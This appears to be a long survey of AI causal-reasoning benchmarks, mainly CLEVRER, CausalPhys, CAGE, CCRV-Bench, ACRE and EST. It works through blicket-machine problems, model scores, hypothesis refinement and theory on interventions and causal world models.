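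*Think before You Simulate* (2025) describes a system that uses symbolic reasoning to direct neural networks on counterfactual questions, and reports the best results at the time on all four question types. Newer scores are harder to compare with the original ones. According to *Causal-JEPA* (2026), the server that marks answers for the official test videos is no longer available, so that study used the validation videos. *PhysMind* (2026) and *Asking the World* (2026) both use 1,000 validation videos with 4,280 questions, none descriptive. An overall score on this set covers a very different mix of questions from CLEVRER as a whole, where 72% are descriptive.

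*What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) reports results on 105 counterfactual CLEVRER questions, each with exactly one correct option, for models trained by rewarding correct answers. After training, the accuracy of a model with eight billion parameters rose from 37.1% to 41.9% with the video and from 17.1% to 27.6% without it. A smaller model gained 19.0 points with the video and 20.0 without it, while a version of Google's Gemma gained 22.9 and 5.7. The set is small, and the eight-billion-parameter model's gain with video could be due to chance. The gains without video can't come from better perception of the scene. The models may have learned the answer format, which answers were common, or how to infer something from the wording.

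Writing out the reasoning doesn't reliably help either. *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (2026) trained a small model to write a chain of reasoning that pointed to the relevant objects in the video. The model got 87.0% of individual items right. Compared with a model trained only on final answers, it did better on descriptive questions, about equally well on explanatory ones, and worse on predictive and counterfactual ones. Pointing to objects seems to have helped the model only with describing what the video showed.

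Some evidence also suggests that what models learn from these videos is specific to them. In *DynaPix* (2026), a model had to pick out the true continuation of a scene. Training on CLEVRER videos raised its accuracy on CLEVRER from 42.1% to 86.7%. Its accuracy also rose on scenes from two other simulators. On Physion it went from 17.5% to 48.4%, and on MoVi-A, where the model had started at 39.3%, it reached 48.1%. Some of what the model had learned about motion carried over, but it was much less accurate on these scenes than on CLEVRER.

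### Asking for the reasoning as well as the answer

In CLEVRER, a system only has to judge the answer options it is given, so it can be right for the wrong reasons. Several benchmarks from 2026 address this by also examining how a model explains its answer. They mostly use photographs or other scenes more varied than CLEVRER's.

*Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced CausalPhys, a set of 3,062 questions about images and videos. The questions cover perception, what will happen next, the effects of a change, and how to reach a goal. For each question, experts drew a graph of the objects, properties and events involved, with arrows from causes to effects. The model being tested writes an explanation and an answer, and a language model checks how much of the graph appears in the explanation.

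The best model in the study, InternVL3, answered 59% of the questions correctly. Its explanations mentioned about 70% of the items in the graphs but only 31% of the causal links between them. The other models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, also mentioned a larger share of the items than of the links. All of these models are now well behind the strongest ones, so the gap may have narrowed.

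An experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2-VL-7B, shows why it can be useful to score explanations separately. Training on answers alone raised its accuracy from 53% to 68%, but the share of causal links in its explanations fell from 21% to 9%. When Tang and colleagues also trained it on explanations based on the graphs, accuracy reached 71% and the share of links rose to 26%. The fall to 9% may mean only that the model learned to write shorter explanations, not that it understood less, because it also mentioned far fewer of the objects and events.

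ViLCaR has about 12,500 items and separately tests identifying the relevant facts, connecting them in a chain of reasoning, and answering the question. Pratama, Han and Ding (2026) tested one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in *Diagnosing Causal Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Structured Relevance Graphs*. The model scored 0.763 for its answers but only 0.458 for identifying the relevant facts. Adding causal graphs to the prompt raised the relevant-facts score to 0.488 and the reasoning score from 0.652 to 0.690. The answer score hardly changed, at 0.768.

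However, some of ViLCaR's questions are causal only in a loose sense. One asks whether two people have just married, and the relevant facts include a wedding dress and a decorated cake. These are good evidence of a wedding, but they didn't cause it. Seeing a colleague take an aspirin and concluding that she has a headache is the same kind of inference.

In CAGE, the model has to write a short causal chain before it answers, such as "strong wind → force on umbrellas → umbrellas topple". Hoang and Hasan (2026), in *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning*, used GPT-4o to generate 49,500 questions about 5,500 photographs, covering all three of Pearl's levels. They scored the quality of each model's ordinary written answers and of its chains. The gap is the difference between the two scores divided by the written-answer score, so 0 means that the chains were as good as the answers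 and 1 means that the chains scored zero.

Seven of the eight models in the main experiment, all fairly old, had a gap of about 0.5 or more. The eighth, LLaVA-NeXT, had a gap of 0.03. Among newer models, Qwen3-VL had a gap of 0.31 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had practically none. Hoang and Hasan interpret a large gap as a sign that a model writes fluent causal language without understanding causation, but at least part of it comes from models not following instructions. CogVLM2 left out the chain and wrote only text in 81% of its responses. Qwen-VL-Chat had a gap of 0.50 when it had to write the chain first and 0.14 when it could write the answer first.

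*CCRV-Bench* (Gao, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests whether a model can still explain cause and effect under restrictions on how it answers. It starts with 800 questions about 100 photographs and adds four variants of each. A variant might replace the names of objects with labels such as "Node_A", require the coordinates of an object, include a false statement that the model must reject, or limit the length of the answer. A response earns a third of the credit for identifying the right objects, a third for the mechanism and a third for the conclusion, but later parts count only if the earlier ones are correct.

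GPT-5.5 scored 89.3% on the original questions and 79.0% on the variants. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 89.8% on the originals but only 60.1% on the variants. Asking for coordinates lowered scores the most on average. Including a false statement raised every model's score, possibly because it drew attention to the relevant part of the picture, or because these variants had different content and scoring criteria.

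Gao and colleagues emphasise that the average drop was largest on questions about the outcome of a change, at 22.3 points, compared with 12.7 points on questions about identifying a cause. But the 14 models started from a higher average on the outcome questions, about 82% against 74%, and with the restrictions the two averages were nearly equal, at about 59% and 62%. The restrictions therefore reduced performance more on the outcome questions, but left them only slightly harder than the cause questions.

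In CLEVRER, a physics engine can determine the answer to a "what if" question by rerunning the scene without, for example, the red sphere. All four of these benchmarks give up that advantage, since nobody can rerun the scene in a photograph of a beach with a stronger wind. In CAGE, GPT-4o also wrote the reference answers, and in CCRV-Bench, GPT-5.1 wrote them from causal relations that people had checked. GPT-5.1 also marked the CCRV-Bench responses. When three people marked a sample of 280 responses, their majority verdict on whether a response was fully correct matched GPT-5.1's in 77.5% of cases. With that much disagreement, the two-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on the restricted questions is weak evidence about which model reasons better.

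## How does ACRE test learning causes from a few examples?

In CATER and CLEVRER, a system can learn all the causal rules during training, but in ACRE part of the rule changes with every problem. A red cube that lights the machine in one problem may do nothing in the next. The system has to work out from six context panels which objects are "blickets", the ones that light the machine, and then answer four queries.

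### One problem, four kinds of query

Zhang and colleagues use the first three panels to introduce the machine, showing a blicket and a non-blicket on it, each alone and then both together. The last three panels show combinations of other objects, and the machine lights up in one or two of these panels. A problem has five to eight different objects in total. The order of the panels doesn't affect the answers, although Xu and colleagues' table marks ACRE as temporal.

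The problem below closely follows an example from the ACRE paper.

| Panel | Objects on the machine | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | grey cube | lit |
| 2 | cyan cube | dark |
| 3 | grey cube, cyan cube | lit |
| 4 | purple cube, yellow cylinder | lit |
| 5 | yellow cylinder | dark |
| 6 | purple cube, red cylinder, green cylinder | lit |

Under the OR rule, one blicket is enough to light the machine. Each of the six objects either is or isn't a blicket, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible sets of blickets before any evidence. Panel 1 shows that the grey cube is a blicket, and panels 2 and 5 rule out the cyan cube and the yellow cylinder. Something must have lit the machine in panel 4, so the purple cube is a blicket too. The red and green cylinders may or may not each be blickets, which leaves four possible sets.

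The right answer to a query is "activated" if the machine would light up under all the remaining sets, "inactivated" if it would stay dark under all of them, and "undetermined" if it would light up under some of them but not others. The third column below shows how often the machine was lit when the object was on it, which is the only information a system relying on covariation would use.

| Query type | Object | Lit panels | Right answer | Reason |
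|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | grey cube | 2 of 2 | activated | It lit the machine alone. |
| Indirect | purple cube | 2 of 2 | activated | The yellow cylinder can't explain panel 4. |
| Screening-off | cyan cube | 1 of 2 | inactivated | It failed alone, and the grey cube explains panel 3. |
| Backward-blocking | red cylinder | 1 of 1 | undetermined | The purple cube is enough to explain panel 6. |

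Counting gives the right answer for the grey and purple cubes but the wrong one for the red cylinder, which has the same perfect record as the grey cube even though it was never tested alone. The cyan cube's record of one in two looks inconclusive, but panel 2 settles the question because it shows that cube alone. A system could answer correctly just by finding that panel, so screening-off questions are mainly difficult for systems that average over panels.

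The word "backward" comes from the order of events in experiments with children. The children first saw two objects light the machine together, then saw one light it alone, so they had to go back and reconsider the other. In ACRE, all the panels are available from the start.

Two of the four queries in each problem are about single objects. For the other two, which Zhang and colleagues call interventional, they add objects to a dark panel, but the system doesn't choose which ones. Adding the purple cube to panel 5 would light the machine. Adding the red and green cylinders instead would light it under three of the four remaining sets, but the right answer is still "undetermined" because ACRE's answers don't reflect how likely a result is.

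A combination of objects can have a definite answer even when the individual objects don't. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of puzzles for training language models, includes an example in its text version of ACRE. A yellow sphere and a red cylinder light the machine together, and neither ever appears without the other. We can't tell whether either particular object is a blicket, but at least one must be, so the pair is certain to light the machine. Zhang and colleagues count such queries as indirect.

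### The original results

ACRE measures accuracy in two ways. Query accuracy is the share of queries that a system answers correctly, and problem accuracy is the share of problems in which it answers all four queries correctly. Random guessing gives 33.3% query accuracy and 1.19% problem accuracy. Always answering "activated" gives 37.3% and 1.87% over the whole dataset.

Zhang and colleagues divided the 30,000 problems into three equal splits. In the standard split, the training and test problems come from the same distribution. In the compositionality split, the test objects have combinations of shape, material and colour that never occur in training. In the systematicity split, the machine lights up in three panels per problem during training and in four during testing.

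*ACRE: Abstract Causal REasoning Beyond Covariation* tests three hybrid systems and seven neural networks that learned only from the right answers. Each hybrid uses an image network to identify the objects and the machine's state, and a separate method to reason about them.

The simplest hybrid, NS-RW, is the covariation baseline. It scores each object by how often the machine was lit when the object was on it, and bases its prediction on the highest-scoring object in the query.

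The best hybrid, NS-Opt, works as follows:

1. It turns the six panels into a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each panel and a column for each object and for the machine.
2. For each column, it fits a small network that predicts the column's values from the other columns. Together these networks define a graph of what influences what.
3. It adjusts all the networks to reproduce the table as closely as possible, on condition that the graph has no loops. If W is the matrix of influence strengths, the condition is tr(e^(W∘W) − I) = 0, where W∘W is W with each entry squared. The expression adds up the strengths of all possible loops, so it is zero only when there are none.
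4. For a query, it enters the objects present and finds the value for the machine, between 0 and 1, that best fits the graph. Cut-off points turn this value into one of the three answers.

The table shows results on the standard split. CNN-BERT had the highest query accuracy of the seven neural networks. The shares of each query type come from *Supplementary Material for ACRE* by Zhang, Jia and colleagues.

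| Measure | Share of queries | MXGNet | CNN-BERT | NS-RW | NS-Opt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 36.92% | 27.73% | 52.24% | 88.88% | 91.64% |
| Indirect | 11.73% | 29.63% | 44.50% | 99.29% | 69.25% |
| Screening-off | 24.71% | 14.88% | 42.59% | 7.21% | 85.37% |
| Backward-blocking | 26.65% | 59.09% | 32.15% | 1.66% | 11.98% |
| All queries | 100% | 33.01% | 43.56% | 46.61% | 66.29% |
| Whole problems | – | 1.00% | 3.50% | 6.45% | 27.00% |

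NS-RW scored about as high as a system can by using covariation alone. Direct and indirect queries make up just under half of the total, and it got nearly all of those right and nearly all the others wrong. This confirms that the query types work as Zhang and colleagues intended. A system that scores well above 50% must be using something other than simple counting.

NS-Opt did, but it got only 27% of problems completely right. If its errors had been spread evenly, the figure would have been about 19%. It was higher because the errors were concentrated in backward-blocking queries, so problems without those queries were much easier for it.

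On backward-blocking queries, NS-Opt did far worse than random guessing, probably because it looks for one graph that fits the panels, while the right answer depends on taking into account that several explanations fit. The third hybrid, NS-PC, looks for causes by testing which variables are statistically independent. It got 20.50% of backward-blocking queries and 59.26% of all queries right. Zhang and colleagues think that six panels are too few for its tests to be reliable.

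### Did MXGNet recognise missing evidence?

MXGNet, a network originally designed for visual pattern puzzles, had the highest score on backward-blocking queries and the lowest score overall. Its 59.09% on backward-blocking doesn't show that it recognised when the evidence was insufficient, because the right answer to these queries is always "undetermined". A program that gave this answer to every query would score 100% on them without looking at the panels.

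The other scores offer a check on whether MXGNet was doing something similar. The right answer is always "activated" for indirect queries and "inactivated" for screening-off queries. If a network ignores the panels and gives each of the three answers at a fixed rate, its accuracy on indirect queries is the rate at which it answers "activated", and the same goes for the other two answers. Its three accuracies therefore add up to about 100%, whereas those of a perfect system add up to 300%.

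MXGNet's add up to 103.6% on the standard split, 108.3% on the compositionality split and 104.4% on the systematicity split. NS-Opt's add up to 166.6% on the standard split.

A total near 100% doesn't by itself prove that a model is guessing. NS-RW's total is 108.2% because it treats backward-blocking queries like indirect ones, but it still gets 89% of direct queries right. MXGNet got 28% of direct queries right, and a network that guessed each answer as often as MXGNet gave it would get about 25%. So MXGNet probably just favoured "undetermined". Counting how often it gave each answer to each type of query would show whether it did.

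The same problem affects one of the researchers' main conclusions, that neural networks tend to rely on covariation. As evidence, they cite simple image networks that did well on indirect queries. One of these, CNN-MLP, got 87.61% of them right on the systematicity split. But its overall score on that split was 37.45%, slightly below the 37.61% from always answering "activated". It got 71% of direct queries right, compared with 92% for NS-RW and about 62% for always answering "activated". CNN-MLP seems to have been strongly biased toward one answer and only weakly sensitive to covariation.

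### Six panels or 6,000 problems?

ACRE counts as few-shot because each problem has only six panels. But the original systems first trained on 6,000 other problems from the same split, each with four answered queries, which is more practice than any child in the blicket experiments had.

A network can learn from those 24,000 examples that one blicket is always enough to activate the machine, that the first three panels always follow the same pattern, and which situations the designers count as "undetermined". In a new problem, it then only has to find out which objects are blickets.

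A language model that receives one problem in its prompt doesn't get this practice. Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues (2023) converted ACRE to text in *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners*. In their prompt, they explain that some objects may contain a device that turns on a light, and ask whether the light is on, off or undetermined. They don't explain that one such object is enough to turn on the light, or when to answer "undetermined". The model has to infer these rules from the panels or have learned them in its general training, which may have included descriptions of blicket experiments.

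Without training on the task, LLaMA2-7B, a small language model, got 1.4% of the text queries right, far below chance, probably because it often didn't give a valid answer. Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2025), in *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?*, measured 26.4% for the same model. After training on 24,000 examples, it reached 99.7% in Gendron and colleagues' tests. Learning the answer format can't account for all of the improvement, since valid but random answers would score only 33%.

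Gendron and colleagues also made a symbolic version in which each object is a number and the answers are 0, 1 and 2. The model trained on the text version got 66.2% right on the symbolic version. A copy trained on the symbolic version got 100% on it but 56.8% on the text. Both versions have the same logic, which means that much of what each copy learned depended on how the problem was written. Training on the text version didn't help RoBERTa, an older language model, which reached only 37%.

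Yun and colleagues trained only LLaMA2-7B's input layer, which converts words into lists of numbers, and left the rest of the network unchanged. This also gave nearly perfect results on ACRE's text version. One interpretation is that the model could already do the necessary reasoning and only needed the input in a suitable form.

But they also found reasons for caution. In an experiment with RAVEN, a set of pattern puzzles, they trained the input layer on one type of puzzle and measured how quickly the model then learned others. Training with randomly shuffled answers helped almost as much as training with the right ones, so the model had mostly benefited from getting used to the vocabulary, and little of the logic had carried over.

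High accuracy after training on 24,000 examples shows that a model can learn a procedure for solving blicket problems. It would be better evidence that the model can work out an unfamiliar causal system from a few observations if it were accurate when given a single problem in a prompt, provided it hadn't met similar problems in training.

### Later systems trained on the images

Later networks did far better than the original seven. The table gives the query accuracy listed by Yun and colleagues, who also built the two LLaMA2 systems. For these, they trained a new image network and left the language model unchanged.

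| System | Standard | Compositionality | Systematicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| NS-Opt (2021) | 66.3% | 69.0% | 67.4% |
| Aloe | – | 91.8% | 93.9% |
| IV-CL | 93.0% | 93.2% | 92.6% |
| LRR | – | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B, whole images | 75.8% | 77.7% | 71.7% |
| LLaMA2-7B, separate picture of each object | 95.5% | 97.5% | 86.5% |

Ding and colleagues tested Aloe, the object-based network that also did well on CLEVRER, using the settings they had chosen for CATER without adjusting them for ACRE. Aloe answered 78.81% of backward-blocking queries correctly on the compositionality split and 94.48% on the systematicity split. On the same splits, it got 96.8% and 98.97% of screening-off queries right, so unlike MXGNet, it didn't do well on backward-blocking by favouring one answer.

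Ding and colleagues see this as evidence against the idea that neural networks can only find correlations. It shows that a network can learn to answer the queries that simple counting gets wrong. It is less clear that this is general causal reasoning, because backward-blocking cases have a recognisable pattern. The object has never been on an unlit machine, and whenever the machine was lit, something else could have been responsible. A network could learn this pattern from thousands of examples and fail if the machine followed a different rule. Ding and colleagues themselves warn that hidden biases could keep such benchmarks from measuring what they are supposed to.

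The original networks may also have failed for reasons other than poor causal reasoning. Luo and colleagues trained the same type of network on different visual tasks before training it on ACRE. Networks that first learned to locate objects in ordinary photographs reached 83.81% on the compositionality split, while those that first learned to count objects in CATER-style scenes reached at most 44.04%, about the same as the best neural network in 2021. The causal task was the same in each case, so the difference must come from how well the network had learned to represent the scene.

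Yun and colleagues' results also suggest that poor perception causes some of the errors. Giving LLaMA2 a separate picture of each object, instead of the whole image, raised its accuracy on the standard split by almost 20 points. But NS-Opt had a separate network for recognising objects and got most direct and screening-off queries right, so its failure on backward-blocking queries must come mainly from its reasoning.

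### Language models and hypothesis refinement

In Gendron and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 got 27.2% of queries right on the text version, which is below chance, and 51.2% on the symbolic version. Prompting it to reason step by step lowered both scores. With step-by-step prompting on the text version, the GPT models did disproportionately well on backward-blocking queries. As with MXGNet, this may be only because they answered "undetermined" too often.

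Other researchers reported GPT-4 scores much higher than 27.2%. Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, tested a slightly later version of the model on 100 text problems, and it answered 64.0% of queries correctly. Yun and colleagues list 66.4%. The task was essentially the same, so the difference probably comes from the model version and the test setup, including the prompt and how the software extracts an answer from the reply. The 27.2% is therefore weak evidence about GPT-4's reasoning.

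Qiu and colleagues also tested a method called hypothesis refinement. The model doesn't answer the queries itself. Instead, it goes through these steps:

1. It proposes up to five hypotheses, each of which labels every object as a blicket, not a blicket or undetermined.
2. A conventional program applies each hypothesis to the six context panels and selects the one that gets the most right.
3. If this hypothesis gets any panels wrong, the model sees the errors and proposes new ones, for up to three rounds.
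4. The program uses the final hypothesis to answer the four queries.

| Method, with GPT-4 | Queries | Whole problems |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 64.0% | 28.0% |
| Most common of five answers | 65.0% | 29.0% |
| Refinement with the model as its own checker | 70.0% | 32.0% |
| One hypothesis, applied by the program | 78.2% | 45.0% |
| Five hypotheses per round, up to three rounds | 82.5% | 59.0% |

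About three-quarters of the gain in query accuracy came from having the model state one hypothesis, which the program then applied. Problem accuracy gained more from the extra hypotheses and rounds. Using a single hypothesis also keeps the four answers consistent, whereas direct answers can contradict each other.

The program makes the task easier because it has the OR rule built in. With Anthropic's Claude 2, problem accuracy rose from 6% with direct answers to 55% with refinement. When Claude 2 applied the final hypotheses itself, it still got 43% of problems right. So using the program to answer the queries accounts for only part of the improvement, although the program had also helped to select those hypotheses.

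The method can't solve every possible ACRE problem, because labels for individual objects can't record that at least one of two objects must be a blicket. In *REASONING GYM*'s problem, the yellow sphere and red cylinder are both undetermined, but together they are certain to light the machine. In the earlier example, the red and green cylinders are also both undetermined, but together they might not light it. A program that uses only the labels has to give the same answer in both cases. This probably affects few problems, since indirect queries of all kinds make up only about 12% of all queries.

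General-purpose models can also take the original images. Yun and colleagues list GPT-4o at 62.6% on the standard split, slightly below GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which were given text descriptions instead. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its score is a poor measure of what the strongest models can do now.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, examined how much of the difficulty comes from perception. They had vision-language models describe each image separately and then solve the problem using the descriptions, so the models couldn't compare images until the second step. On ACRE and two other sets of visual puzzles, this worked better than giving the models all the images at once. A weaker model using a stronger one's descriptions did nearly as well as the stronger model working alone.

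When they read the models' reasoning, they attributed about 80% of failures to perception. Better perception may fix fewer failures than that, because they assigned each failure to its earliest mistake. If a model misread a panel, the failure counts only as perceptual, even if the model would also have reasoned badly. Still, these models had trouble with visual recognition on ACRE, which Zhang and colleagues designed to require little of it.

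ACRE leaves two abilities untested. The first is choosing which evidence to collect. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) adds this in a variant called ActiveACRE, where the player sees one trial with eight objects and can then run seven experiments. The second is abandoning a whole type of rule when the evidence contradicts it, for example when the machine turns out to need two blickets instead of one. ACRE can't test this because all 30,000 problems follow the OR rule. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) reviews earlier tests of AI systems, including some with blicket machines, and concludes that none had shown a system revising its range of hypotheses when that range proved inadequate.

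## What must a benchmark add to test reasoning about interventions?

An ACRE system has to work with the results of six trials that it didn't choose. That is enough for some causal questions, but no amount of watching can answer others, which require the system to change something itself or see what happened when somebody else did.

### The lamp and the timer

Suppose a camera photographs a lamp and a machine, side by side, every minute. Both are on in half of the pictures and off in the rest. At least two arrangements would produce these pictures. A hidden timer might switch both on together at random, or the lamp might come on at random and its light might activate the machine.

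The pictures fit both arrangements equally well, and adding more wouldn't change that. Exact times wouldn't distinguish the arrangements either, because the timer could switch on the lamp a second before the machine. But if someone intervenes and works the lamp by hand, the two arrangements give different results.

| | Hidden timer drives both | Lamp drives the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Machine is on when the camera shows the lamp on | 100% | 100% |
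| Machine is on when someone switches the lamp on | 50% | 100% |
| Machine is on when someone switches the lamp off | 50% | 0% |

In Pearl's notation, P(machine on | lamp on) is 1 in both columns, but P(machine on | do(lamp on)) is 0.5 with the timer and 1 without it. If the machine stays off even once after someone switches on the lamp, the lamp doesn't drive it. Successes are less conclusive. If both arrangements seemed equally likely at first, five activations in a row would still leave a probability of 1 in 33 that a timer was responsible.

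### What watching can and can't settle

The problem extends beyond lamps. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* shows that every set of causal mechanisms has a rival that produces the same passive data but gives different results under some intervention. Where the variables depend on each other, a single hidden variable that determines all of them, like the timer, is enough to build the rival. For some sets of mechanisms, the results of interventions do determine all the counterfactuals, but a set drawn at random has probability zero of being one of these. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) similarly found that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, a topological term for a negligibly small set.

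Passive data can also be misleading about the effect of an intervention. In a medical example from the work on Pearl's hierarchy, 74% of the patients who took a drug survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't. Yet if everyone took it, 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. The drug helps patients with natural resistance to the disease and harms the rest. Doctors mostly prescribe it for a symptom that only resistant patients develop, so most of the people who take it had a good chance of surviving anyway. In another example, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover, but treating everyone would raise the recovery rate to 75%, because the patients who need the treatment to recover never get it.

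It is still possible to draw causal conclusions from passive data, but they have to rest partly on assumptions. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) point out in *Causal Inference* that these assumptions go beyond what the study of associations needs. For example, anyone who knew that nothing hidden affects both the lamp and the machine, and that the machine can't affect the lamp, could conclude from the pictures alone that the lamp drives the machine.

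Benchmarks have such assumptions built in. In ACRE, the generating program decides which objects go on the machine, and only those objects affect whether it lights up. A system that has learned this in training can treat the panels as the results of experiments, even though it didn't run them.

A machine this reliable also removes the difference between interventions and counterfactuals. Once you know which objects are blickets, you know what the machine will do with any set of objects and what it would have done last time without the red cube. Experiments alone usually can't establish what would have happened, but they can when the cause fully determines the effect. So a benchmark with a reliable OR machine can't test counterfactual reasoning separately. It would need a machine that sometimes fails, or one with hidden conditions that vary from trial to trial.

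### Predicting, learning from others, and choosing

A benchmark that claims to test reasoning about interventions may test whether a system can predict the result of a described intervention, learn from interventions that someone else made, or choose its own interventions. A system could be good at one of these and bad at the others.

| Benchmark | Predicts a described intervention | Learns from others' interventions | Chooses interventions |
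|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER | yes, such as removing an object | no | no |
| ACRE | yes, adding objects to a dark panel | yes, six context panels | no |
| Alchemy | only as part of playing well | no | yes, which stone goes in which potion |
| EST | only as part of playing well | yes, four context panels | yes, which objects go on the machine |

ACRE's "yes" for prediction is weak. Under the OR rule, everything already in Zhang and colleagues' dark panel must be a non-blicket, so the answer depends only on the new objects. The query picture also shows a set of objects on a table, like any other, so a system can ignore the intervention without losing accuracy. Adding objects to a lit panel would be no better, because the machine would stay lit. Removing an object from a lit panel would be harder, because the system would have to work out whether any of the remaining objects was a blicket.

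CLEVRER's questions about removed objects require a system to predict how the scene would change, at least when the removal makes a difference. But the system is never told whether its prediction was right, and it can't use the result of one removal to choose what to remove next.

Xu and colleagues' revision renamed the "interventional" column "interactive", but a system can interact with something without intervening on it. For example, someone could walk around the lamp or ask for last Tuesday's pictures indefinitely, and the two arrangements would remain equally likely. An action, even working the switch, counts as an intervention only if the hidden causes don't influence when it happens. If a player switches on the lamp only after hearing the timer click, the machine will be on every time, and the player may wrongly credit the lamp.

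The system has to be able to act during the test, but not necessarily during training. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) found that agents can learn strategies for experimenting from recorded data alone, even in an environment seen as pixels. Language models trained only to predict the next word could also apply such strategies in new cases when the prompt contained a few examples with explanations. A benchmark can therefore use a fixed set of recorded games for training and still test how a system chooses interventions, as long as the test responds to what the system does.

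### How much does a correct prediction show?

Questions about described interventions are the easiest to add to a benchmark, since nobody has to build a world that responds. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a result that bears on how much good answers would show. It concerns an agent that has to keep making good decisions after someone intervenes on its environment. The agent's regret is the amount by which its expected payoff falls short of the best possible. If regret stays low across a large enough range of interventions, an observer can almost always reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's decisions. The model is exact when regret is zero, and its errors grow in proportion to regret when regret is small.

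A simplified case with the lamp illustrates how decisions can reveal a causal probability:

1. An agent bets at even odds on whether the machine will be on. The bet has no effect on the machine.
2. An experimenter tells the agent that she will switch on the lamp with probability q, and otherwise force the machine off.
3. Let p be the probability that the machine is on after someone switches on the lamp. The machine will then be on with probability p × q, so a good agent bets on "on" only if p × q is more than 1/2.
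4. The experimenter raises q from zero and notes where the bet changes. At that point, p = 1/(2q).

If the agent changes its bet at q = 0.5, it is acting as if the lamp always activates the machine. If it hasn't changed its bet by the time q reaches 1, it is acting as if p is at most 0.5, which fits the timer.

Training won't necessarily give an agent such a model. Richens and Everitt note that if the training data don't determine the causal structure, the agent can't learn it and so can't adapt. This applies to an agent that has seen only the camera's pictures.

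The theorem also makes strong assumptions. The agent has to do well under interventions on every variable, including random mixtures of interventions, and it receives a description of each one. The best decision has to depend on the state of the environment, and the decision can't change anything that affects the payoff. This last restriction would exclude games like Alchemy, where each action changes the stones, but Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed it in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

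An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that real agents have to detect changes through their own senses. Richens and Everitt reply that an agent that copes without a description of the change could also cope with one, so the theorem covers it. That is right, but their reply leaves out agents that do badly only because they didn't notice the change. The post's other objection is harder to answer. Even if an observer can reconstruct a causal model from an agent's behaviour, that doesn't show that the agent contains a separate model and consults it. This matters less for a benchmark, which only measures behaviour.

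A later theorem concerns goals instead of interventions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent that can reliably reach goals with many steps must have learned to predict what its actions do. For example, if an action produces a certain result half the time, and an agent does as well as possible on all goals of up to 51 steps, one can work out that probability from its choices to within 0.1. The choices of an agent that is optimal only for immediate goals don't help narrow down such probabilities. The proof assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment, so it doesn't cover Alchemy or EST, where the causal rule is hidden.

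These results are a reason to vary the interventions widely. ACRE only adds objects, and many of CLEVRER's questions only remove them. A system could learn to handle added or removed objects and still fail if an object started somewhere else or moved twice as fast.

### Choosing the next trial

Suppose there are three objects, A, B and C, and the machine follows the OR rule. At first there are eight hypotheses about which of them are blickets. The machine lights up when A and B are on it, and again when B and C are. Five hypotheses remain: the blickets are B alone, A and B, B and C, A and C, or all three.

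B may seem the obvious object to test next because it was on the machine both times. One way to check is to calculate how many bits of information each trial would give on average. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If all five hypotheses are equally likely, identifying the right one takes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits.

With B alone, the machine lights under four of the five hypotheses. If it lights, those four remain and the uncertainty falls from 2.32 bits to 2. If it stays dark, the blickets must be A and C, and the uncertainty falls to zero. The average gain is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits. Because each hypothesis predicts a definite result, the average gain also equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), where p is the probability that the machine lights.

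| Trial | Hypotheses under which the machine lights | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| A alone, or C alone | 3 of 5 | 0.97 bits |
| B alone | 4 of 5 | 0.72 bits |
| A and C together | 4 of 5 | 0.72 bits |
| A and B again | 5 of 5 | 0 bits |

So A or C is a better choice than B because the result is harder to predict, but the practical difference is small here. A player who starts with A and continues sensibly needs 2.4 trials on average to identify all the blickets, while one who starts with B needs 2.6. A benchmark that measures how well a system chooses needs more objects than this, or good and bad choices will produce nearly the same scores.

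The best trial also depends on how common blickets are. If each object independently has a one in four chance of being a blicket, the hypothesis that only B is one becomes much more likely than any other. Testing A and C together is then the best choice, with an expected gain of almost exactly 1 bit of information, compared with 0.95 for A alone and 0.63 for B alone. A system needs some idea of how the problems are generated to choose well, so designers should either give it that information or let it practice enough to find out.

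A player who chooses tests efficiently can still be left with a wrong assumption about the rule. Suppose the player tests A, then C, and the machine stays dark both times. Under the OR rule, B must be the only blicket, and another trial would reveal nothing. But if all three objects are blickets, a machine that follows an AND rule, lighting only with two blickets on it together, would have given the same four results. Testing B alone would show which rule applies, but a player who is certain of the OR rule has no reason to do it. People do seem to look for this kind of evidence. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* cites a 2024 study by Jiang and Lucas in which people chose interventions that were informative about the general causal structure instead of the immediate task.

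### What the test has to contain

To test the choice of interventions, a benchmark has to begin with evidence that leaves several hypotheses open. Each EST episode has nine objects, of which one to four are blickets, giving 255 possible sets of blickets. The four context panels can divide these sets into at most 16 groups, so many sets usually remain possible. A system's accuracy before its first trial is still worth checking. One of Xu and colleagues' learning agents solved 14% of episodes at that point, possibly because it had learned a bias in the data.

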